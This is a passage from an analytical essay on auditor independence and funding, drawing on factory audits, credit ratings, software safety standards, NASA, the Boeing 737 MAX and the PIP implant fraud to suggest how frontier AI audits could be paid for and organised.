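Other studies compare audits by who paid. Multinational companies send auditors to supplier factories to check for problems such as child labour or locked fire exits. Either the company or the factory (or the factory's agent) pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits by one large auditing firm. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who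 had audited the factory before.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain these gaps. The main results also held when they dropped audits done for outside certification schemes, which a factory might pay for when it has just fixed its problems and wants a certificate. The researchers' *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concludes that the evidence supports rotating auditors and not letting the audited organisation pay.

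Who paid the auditor had a modest effect on the number of violations reported. Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member of the team was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so about four courses matched the difference associated with changing who paid. Poor training could easily offset the gains from a reform that secured independent funding for evaluators.

Bond ratings provide a longer-running comparison. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before the change and about the same afterwards. Its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, which is hard to explain as a general improvement in accuracy. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo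 and colleagues, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Who could pay for AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for urgent research on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on developers, and for progress towards such models by the end of the year. Evidence on the alternatives is limited, so they did not recommend one. Some of the most prominent arrangements announced since then still let developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI selected the evaluators they gave inside access to in the autumn, and Anthropic is a funder of the evaluation plan it announced with Accenture.

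**The developer pays.** This is the simplest model and the easiest to expand, and some evaluators, such as Apollo Research, already charge developers. Payment in advance helps a little, because the developer cannot withhold the fee after a bad report. New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement with the credit rating agencies in 2008. But the developer can still refuse to renew the contract. A multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel would delay the pressure to please the developer until the final year.

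Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company. Two companies paying the top amount would together provide slightly more than the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million in annual funding. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money.

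This resembles the first half of the Gujarat package. A developer could no longer punish a particular evaluator by ending its contract, but it could threaten to leave the fund. If five companies contributed equally, one departure would cost the fund a fifth of its budget. The contributors also share an interest in mild standards. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, convene the founding members and provide the initial money. They also propose a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would have little power over a company willing to quit.

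Paying auditors from a fund also doesn't give them access to a developer's confidential information. Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to get such information, whereas outsiders examining AI have struggled to get it. Even a legal duty to submit an audit may not ensure that one takes place. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they failed to submit one, yet about 30% submitted none in a typical year of the trial. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others may have submitted nothing because they had the most to hide.

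The law could require every frontier developer to pay a levy that funds audits. No developer could then quit in protest, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. Developers would instead put pressure on the legislators who set the rate and on whoever administers the money. If an industry body administered it, developers would keep much of the influence they have over a voluntary fund. A government agency would be exposed to political pressure, as the PCAOB was when its overseer cut its budget and replaced most of its board.

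**Donors pay.** Philanthropy already lets METR refuse developers' money, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can decline to renew a grant, just as a developer can decline to renew a contract, and some may prefer alarming findings or hold shares in AI companies. Donor funding also leaves the developer in control of the auditor's access.

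An insurer can pay the auditor. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began with an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers, after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so Brundage and colleagues regard insurers as natural employers of auditors.

That incentive covers only the losses the insurer would have to pay. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster causes $1 billion or $100 billion in damage. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's risks may be too global for ordinary insurance and that the approach would need strong liability laws, since a developer that never has to pay for harm has little reason to buy insurance. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could switch to one with a less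 demanding auditor, much as New York drivers can switch to a less demanding garage.

**Business customers pay.** Hospitals and banks that rely on a model would want to know its faults, and the factory audits suggest that auditors find more when the buyer pays. But each customer would prefer that another paid. Customers that have already built their operations around a model may also not want a report that forces them to replace it.

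**The state pays.** A regulator could appoint the auditor, pay from public funds or developers' fees, and compel the developer to grant access. No other payer could combine all three powers. Pressure would still come from ministers, who may want a national champion to pass its audit, and from developers lobbying them. The Gujarat trial does not show how well officials resist such pressure, because the researchers themselves randomly assigned the auditors and raised the money to pay them.

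Choosing among qualified evaluators by lottery would make it harder to pressure the fund or regulator that administers the money. Annual draws would lose much of what an evaluator learns about a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. A lottery also requires several qualified candidates. In a specialty such as biological risk there may be only one or two, and a developer that knows who will examine its next model can start trying to win their favor early.

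## Degrees of independence in regulated software

Gujarat's reform stopped polluting plants from choosing their own auditors. Safety standards for software rarely go that far. Companies that write software for aircraft, cars and trains do much of the checking themselves, and the standards specify how independent the checker must be from the person who did the work. They generally require more independence when a fault could do more harm.

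The checking consists of verification, which establishes whether the software meets its specification, and validation, which establishes whether it serves its intended use. A program that follows a bad specification passes verification but fails validation.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The engineering association IEEE defines three kinds of independence in its standard 1012. In the 2005 edition, *technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in developing the software (IEEE, 2005). They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools, or first test any tools they share with the developer. The purpose is to catch subtle errors that people close to the design overlook.

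*Managerial independence* means the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They can send their findings to the managers of the whole programme without the developer's approval. *Financial independence* means someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise a developer running late could spend the testing money on finishing the product.

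In the earlier formula for audit quality, technical independence mainly raises d, the chance of finding a fault, and managerial independence mainly raises r, the chance of reporting it. Financial independence helps with both, because checkers find less when they run out of money and may report less when they fear for their budget.

IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each on the three kinds of independence.

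| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the lead contractor, which also does some or all of the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation whose staff work beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
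| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who work beside the builders and check that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE uses "embedded" for checkers who work for the developer. Embedded evaluators of AI, such as METR's team at Anthropic, come from outside the company and are closer to IEEE's "integrated" form.

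The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) was more critical of the modified form than IEEE is, because one office in the lead organisation directs and funds both the developers and the checkers. IEEE rates this form as financially rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget. The Council has the better argument, since a separate budget gives little protection if the manager responsible for the development can change it.

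The form of independence a project needs depends on the software's "integrity level", which runs from 1 to 4. Engineers set the level by combining the worst consequence of an error with the likelihood of the conditions that would trigger it. If an error could kill someone, the software is level 4 when those conditions are probable and level 3 when they are infrequent. Laws and standards generally require classical independence at level 4, and IEEE considers the modified form appropriate at level 3.

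The 2004 edition is no longer current. The active one, which IEEE (2024) lists as 1012-2024, covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

### Industrial plants and cars

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). Among systems that act only in an emergency, a SIL 1 system may fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, while a SIL 4 system must fail less than one time in 10,000. Before relying on a system, a company must have someone assess whether it is safe enough.

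Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from an automation company, reproduces the standard's table of who may carry out an assessment. At safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the assessor can be an independent person, someone with no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, and SIL 3 an independent department or organisation. At these two levels, the more independent assessor is the better choice when the design is new or complex, or when the company has little experience with similar designs. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation, which has separate management and resources.

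An "independent organisation" does not have to be another company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* quotes guidance from the standard's publisher that allows a large firm to use an internal body with its own management and resources. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even to supply an independent person. The independent organisation that assessed a SIL 4 system may therefore be part of the company that developed it.

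Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. According to the automotive site 42how, it provides for three kinds of check. A confirmation review examines a particular document, a functional safety audit examines whether the team followed the required process, and a functional safety assessment judges the safety of the product as a whole, taking the first two into account. For each check, the standard specifies one of four grades of independence.

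| Grade | Is the check compulsory? | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but the standard recommends it | Someone other than the author of the work |
| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the author of the work |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the author's team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

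The full safety assessment has grade I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. A colleague could therefore assess a moderately dangerous system, but not steering or brakes whose failure would rank as ASIL D.

The review of the initial hazard analysis needs I3, the highest degree of independence, whatever the grade of the hazard. That analysis sets the grade, which determines how much independent checking everything else receives. An engineer under pressure to save money could avoid scrutiny by rating a hazard as B instead of D, since no later reviewer would have a duty to look as closely.

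### Aircraft

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, applies independence to individual tasks. It lists "objectives", such as showing that the code matches its requirements. Some of them a company must meet "with independence", which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. The number depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, gives these counts:

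| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 46% |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 30% |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 13% |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | – |

Another widely quoted count of the objectives requiring independence is three lower at every level, at 30, 18, 5 and 2. On either count, moving from level B to level A, which covers the most dangerous software, adds only two objectives but requires independence for 12 more.

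Much of the work at level A still needs no independence, in many cases because the objective is to produce plans, requirements or code, and there is nothing yet for a second person to check. A company cannot make up for a missing check by doing extra work elsewhere, because EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, expects it to satisfy every objective for the assigned level (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*).

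For verification, this is little more than technical independence. The reviewer may have the same boss and budget as the developer. The standard even lets a tool replace the second person if it does the check equally well. That makes sense if the aim is to catch honest mistakes, but a tool would not stop a manager who wanted to hide a fault. For quality assurance, where staff check that the project followed its own plans, independence also includes the authority to ensure that problems are corrected.

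### Railways

European rail standards assign the checks to separate roles. A *verifier* checks that the output of each stage of development is correct and complete, for example that the design covers every requirement. A *validator* judges whether the finished software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. An *assessor*, who must be independent of the project, judges whether the software and its development process achieve the required level of safety.

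Reporting lines matter as much as job titles. Under EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway signalling software, the validator could not report to the project manager at the two highest safety levels. Suppose she finds a fault two weeks before the contractual delivery date. If the project manager decided her pay, he could pressure her to accept a promise to fix it later. Under the rule, she tells him her decision but he has no say in it.

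EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. According to LDRA, another seller of testing tools, the new standard has more detailed requirements for organisational independence and recognises that commercial pressure can compromise safety decisions. It also no longer requires an assessor for software at the lowest level, "basic integrity".

### Quality staff inside the company

American rules for safety laboratories define an in-house checker with unusual precision, though they are not about software. They cover studies that companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as animal tests of a new drug's toxicity. Section 58.35 of the federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, requires every such laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. For each study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct that study.

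The unit belongs to the laboratory and reports to its management, so it has no financial independence from the company. The separation applies study by study, so a scientist in a small laboratory could inspect a colleague's study and later run her own, provided that someone else inspected hers.

The rule is much more demanding about what the unit does. The unit must keep copies of the study plans, inspect each study often enough to protect its integrity, and immediately tell the study director and management about any serious problem. It signs a record of each inspection, giving the date, study phase, inspector's name, problems found and action taken. It then checks that the final report accurately reflects the raw data, and signs a statement in that report listing the dates of its inspections and of its reports to management.

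FDA officials can check that the unit is doing its job because they have a right to see its written procedures and the records of when each inspection took place, what it covered and who carried it out. They may also ask management to certify that the inspections are taking place. The rule's list of what they may see doesn't include the findings, and the FDA has long had a policy of not asking for these during routine inspections, so that the unit can criticise a study frankly.

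The unit cannot stop a laboratory from issuing a study it considers unsound. Quality staff in drug factories have more power. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal rules, gives the factory's unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients and containers. A quality manager who finds a contaminated ingredient can therefore keep it out of production without relying on her superiors to act.

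Rules for medical devices, including software that counts as a device, require less independence of internal auditors. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires impartial audits and forbids auditors from auditing their own work. An engineer who designed an insulin pump's alarm could not audit the alarm's design process, but a teammate under the same manager could. For some devices, European law also requires a certificate from an outside notified body.

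The February 2026 change also gave FDA inspectors more access by ending the device rules' exemption of internal audit reports from routine inspection. Inspectors can now judge whether an internal audit was serious, but an auditor who knows the regulator may read her report has a reason to write more cautiously. The laboratory rules and the device rules now handle this tradeoff differently, and neither approach is obviously wrong.

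### NASA's verification facility

NASA tried to provide all three kinds of independence in its space programme. When the National Research Council examined the Space Shuttle in 1993, several groups were checking its flight software. The developer, IBM, had an internal team that reported to different managers from the programmers. Two other companies, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, also checked it, but reported to NASA at the same level as the development contractors. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director instead of the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding for this work.

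The Council noted that the Air Force and Navy sometimes went further than the Shuttle programme by having the outside checkers report to a group with no connection to the programme being checked. NASA has since moved towards that arrangement. It opened a separate verification facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, and its headquarters safety office now holds the facility's budget.

The facility's staff start work long before there is code to test. Their technical framework, NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), begins with the concept documents and then moves to the requirements. A mistake in a requirement is easy to correct at that stage, and a test written from that requirement would never reveal it.

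NASA's IV&V facility received $43.3 million in the 2024 financial year. About $39 million came from a central account for safety and mission services, and the rest came from the accounts that fund exploration and space operations. Individual missions therefore had little financial power over the people checking their software. But NASA and the White House had a great deal, and they proposed cutting the facility's total funding to $13.8 million for 2026 (Beard, 2025, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*).

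The proposal would also have increased the share of the facility's budget that came from accounts that pay for missions, from about 9% in 2024 to 28% of a smaller total. Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia opposed any cut that would affect the facility's workforce or mission. Congress eventually gave the central account $3.0 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), well above the $2.1 billion in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). That account pays for many other activities, so its total does not show how much the facility received.

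Money also determines how much the checkers examine, so a facility can be independent of every mission it examines and still be too small to examine them properly. In 1993 Intermetrics concentrated on the software for the Shuttle's ascent and descent and looked at other parts only when the programme considered them pressing. The Council warned that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to reduce independent checking when it matters most.

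### One requirement from specification to sign-off

A hypothetical aircraft example shows how these checks fit together. Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after landing to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they rose shortly after take-off, the aircraft could crash, so engineers assign the spoilers' control software to level A.

A requirements engineer writes that the software may raise the spoilers only when both the left and right wheels are carrying weight and the thrust levers are at idle. A reviewer who did not write the requirement compares it with the safety analysis. She notices that the requirement does not cover a broken weight sensor and files a problem report. The engineer adds that the software must treat the aircraft as airborne when a weight sensor is broken, and the reviewer approves the new version.

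A programmer then writes the code, and a tester works out test cases from the requirement instead of the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for the three main conditions. In the first, all three hold and the spoilers rise. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the spoilers stay down. The broken sensor needs further tests.

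| Item | Who produces it | Who checks and signs | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Requirements engineer | A reviewer who did not write it | Review checklist and closed problem report |
| Code | Programmer | A second engineer, who compares it with the requirement | Review record for that version of the code |
| Tests | Tester | A second engineer, who checks the cases, the results and what they covered | Test procedures, results and coverage report |
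| Finished software | Development team | A quality assurance engineer, who confirms that the team followed its plans and dealt with open problems | Signed conformity review |
| Summary of the evidence | Manufacturer | The aviation authority, or someone to whom it has delegated the task | Summary and the authority's approval |

The manufacturer may employ everyone in the first four rows. Only the last check must involve the authority, which samples the evidence rather than repeating all the tests. It can rely on a sample because each record identifies a person and a version of the software.

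If a spoiler rose in flight years later, an investigator could trace the event to the requirement, the four tests and the engineer who approved them. She could then tell whether someone skipped a test, a test was poor or the requirement was wrong. If she had only a statement that an independent team had tested the software, she could not tell which of these had happened.

### The evidence that independence reduces faults

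Committees of experts agreed on these grades of independence without testing them in a trial like the one in Gujarat. IEEE states at the front of standard 1012 that it does not independently test or verify the information in its standards.

Much of the case for separate checkers in software rests on testimony. Air Force representatives told the National Research Council that independent teams had found errors that everyone else would have missed. They also believed that having a capable team gave developers an incentive to do better work. This is plausible, and the Air Force had long experience, but it was also judging a practice it had chosen and paid for.

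Counting the faults that an independent team finds can overstate how much the team helps. If it reports 200 faults and the developer's later tests would have caught 150 of them, the team prevented only 50 from reaching users. Comparing projects with and without independent teams is not much better, because the most dangerous software gets both an independent team and more of every other kind of care. The excellent safety record of airliners has the same limitation, since airliners also benefit from backup systems, trained pilots and decades of accident investigations.

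The evidence is better for the mildest form of independence, a second reader. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili estimated in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that peer reviews catch 60% of defects. These reviewers are typically colleagues of the author, so the figure supports the kind of check that DO-178C requires for a level A requirement, but it is not evidence for moving the reviewer to another department or company.

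Separate people can also make the same mistakes. The 2004 edition of the IEEE standard suggests that two independent sources are unlikely to produce similar errors, but a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already cast doubt on that assumption. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, far more often than chance would explain, evidently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

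A second check is less useful when the checker tends to miss the same faults as the developer. Suppose a developer misses 20% of faults and an independent checker also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If the checker overlooks half of the faults that the developer overlooked, 10% escape. Different methods, tools or training might reduce this overlap, but having a different employer does not.

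The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a second reviewer finds faults, but weak on how many more a separately managed and funded team would find. The argument for separate management relies mainly on evidence of how pressure affects reviewers, including Gujarat's auditors, and seems sound where admitting a fault would be expensive. These industries never rely on separation alone; they also assign each check to a named person and keep a record of it. But the Air Force found that the further a team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could act on them.

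## Where regulated industries' checks failed, and what AI can borrow

Aviation and medical devices both have named checkers, written records and a regulator or certifier, yet both have had disasters that those checks should have prevented. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, and hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants that the manufacturer PIP had filled with industrial silicone. The people doing the checks at Boeing noticed several of the problems but did not tell the regulator, whereas PIP's outside auditor never examined the silicone.

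### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every airliner made in the United States, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows it to let qualified private people examine, test and even issue certificates, and to withdraw that delegation at any time for any reason. Under a programme that began in 2005, the FAA delegates this work to companies, each of which sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. Boeing paid and supervised the members of its unit, then called "authorized representatives", and appointed them with little involvement from the FAA.

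Before that programme, the FAA appointed such engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that communication between the representatives and the FAA then went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to keep the agency's specialists from being overwhelmed with enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed.

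Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or more than 60 representatives per engineer. In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 tasks in certifying the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for the flight-control software known as MCAS, but later delegated these too.

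### What Boeing's representatives knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their different position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing wrote software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

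The House committee found several occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something that might have changed the FAA's view of the aircraft.

| When | What one or more representatives knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
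| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | A representative raised the question inside Boeing, which delivered the aircraft with that weakness |
| 2015–2018 | A test pilot in a simulator had taken over 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew, and no rule required them to tell the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, making the aircraft hard to control | Boeing found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments |
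| 2017 | A cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing went on delivering them |

The committee found no evidence that any of this reached the FAA through the representatives. Boeing disputes the committee's account of 2013. The company's lawyer wrote that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the team would use the name internally and describe the software to outsiders as part of the older system.

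In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. These figures measure perceptions, and some representatives may have had reasons not to answer. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

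The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough. The OIG found that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

An official review committee judged the system as a whole more favourably. In its report (Department of Transportation, 2020), the committee called American commercial aviation a model of safety and warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was already widespread. That record is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it does not justify delegating the safety review of new software that could overpower the pilots.

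Boeing's representatives had a fairly high chance of finding a fault (d in the earlier formula) but a low chance of reporting it to the regulator (r). The main failure was therefore a lack of separation, since Boeing controlled their careers and most of their contact with the FAA. Their narrow remit made this worse. They saw their job as confirming that the design met written requirements, so they could treat a hazard that broke no requirement as outside the FAA's concern.

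The FAA didn't have access to Boeing's test results or enough staff to look for them. One of its employees compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The FAA could dismiss a representative who did the job badly, but it rarely did so, and in one earlier case it took more than three years to act on its concerns about an engineer.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

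Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit, and the U.S. Code forbids the agency from delegating that decision to the company. The company must keep a record of each member's name, duties, qualifications and sample signature. A later FAA notice explains that manufacturers must also give the agency safety-critical information about their airliners and keep it up to date.

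The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate. If the failure of a design feature could be catastrophic or hazardous, the agency must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it lets the company judge whether the feature complies. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction in time, and federal guidelines allowed four seconds. The new rule would have required the FAA to examine that assumption, unless the agency considered the matter routine.

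Supervisors at airliner manufacturers now face civil penalties if they interfere with a representative's work. But the U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, or as giving the representative conflicting duties. A manager who quietly passes over a difficult engineer for promotion may escape the penalty. Under the law, complaints also go first to a company office, which investigates them and reports to the FAA. A 2022 policy partly corrects this by letting representatives speak to FAA certification officials at any time, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

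The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft. Their inspections produced comparable findings over eight months, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026).

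Alternating the inspectors was a sensible test, because if Boeing's inspectors were lenient, they should have found fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA found in its own. But Boeing knew about the comparison and may have been unusually careful while it lasted. The test also covered only whether each aircraft matched its approved design. When the FAA (2026) approved the design of the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August, it said that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Boeing's employees still act for the FAA, but the agency is keeping more control over the new and dangerous parts of a design.

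### The silicone that PIP's auditor did not examine

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a European government has designated to assess products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company, which approved its quality system and later its implant design. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design.

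TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not test finished implants or check the company's purchase records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before these visits. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

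Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

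Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2020 it ruled in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found the company negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

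The PIP case was mainly a failure of scope. TÜV Rheinland checked the company's procedures and design documents, which described a safe implant, but not the implants the factory was making. Poor access contributed, because announced visits gave PIP time to remove the evidence. PIP also chose and paid its auditor, which may have discouraged awkward questions, but a state-appointed and state-paid auditor making the same announced visits could also have missed the fraud. Slow courts weakened accountability, and so did the European ruling, because an auditor that must investigate only when it sees signs of trouble has little reason to look for them.

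The European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make an unannounced visit at least once every three years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made such visits compulsory, but only once every five years, and required auditors to test a sample of devices from the factory. It also generally barred lead auditors from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

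Testing samples without warning addresses what went wrong at PIP far more directly than rotating auditors does. A new lead auditor who read the same documents on an announced visit would probably have reached the same conclusion. But five years is a long time between unannounced visits. PIP cheated for about nine years, so it might have faced only one or two under the later rule.

### Which features carry over to AI

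Requiring more independent audits for riskier AI systems can work if the developer does not set the risk rating alone. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought more FAA scrutiny. The car industry's standard guards against this problem by requiring the most independent review for the hazard analysis that sets the risk rating. Similarly, an outside body could check a developer's estimate of how dangerous a new model might be before testers are chosen.

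Engineers know roughly what a brake or a wing panel can do before they test it, while evaluators partly discover what a model can do by testing it. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the level of assurance largely according to the developer's position in the industry. They recommend their lowest level for frontier AI in general and, as a near-term goal, the next level for the companies closest to the state of the art. That next level gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. This approach is cruder than grading each hazard, but it doesn't require anyone to predict a model's abilities in advance.

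AI developers can easily copy named sign-off, but the signed statement must cover known risks as well as compliance with requirements. Boeing's representatives could honestly confirm that a design met its requirements while knowing about the dangerous result of the 10-second simulator test. A reviewer at an AI developer should therefore sign both that the model met the stated criteria and that she has passed on every result she knows of that suggests a serious risk. The evidence that signatures improve financial audits is mixed, so the main benefit may be that investigators can later establish who knew what.

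Traceable records are also well suited to AI, and developers may find them easier to keep than factories do, because computers can log each training run, test and change automatically. Boeing's emails and meeting notes let investigators reconstruct decisions from years earlier. But records only help prevent failures if an outsider reads them in time, and a company can falsify its own. Auditors should compare them with records held by someone else, such as a supplier. PIP bought too little approved gel to make all the implants it produced, and a cloud provider's bills might similarly show that a developer used much more computing power than it declared.

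Protected reporting lines would address the Boeing failure most directly. A safety researcher at an AI developer needs to be able to report a worrying result to an outside body without first going through her managers or a company office. That body must also be able to understand the result and act on it. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so reporting directly to a regulator does limited good if the regulator defers to the company.

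The most expensive feature to reproduce is an outside inspector who oversees the internal unit. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes and recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine governance and security under public supervision. The paper suggests that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. It examines how regimes divide the work and does not measure which ones produced the best audits, but the FAA's team of 24 engineers is an example of how oversight can fail when the inspector has too few staff.

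Unannounced checks would be easier for AI than for implants in one respect. An auditor could open an ordinary customer account and test whether the public gets the same model, with the same safeguards, that the developer submitted for audit. This would not work for models the developer uses only internally, so the auditor would need standing access to those, without the developer knowing in advance which day or which system the auditor would choose.

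### The objection that AI has no specification

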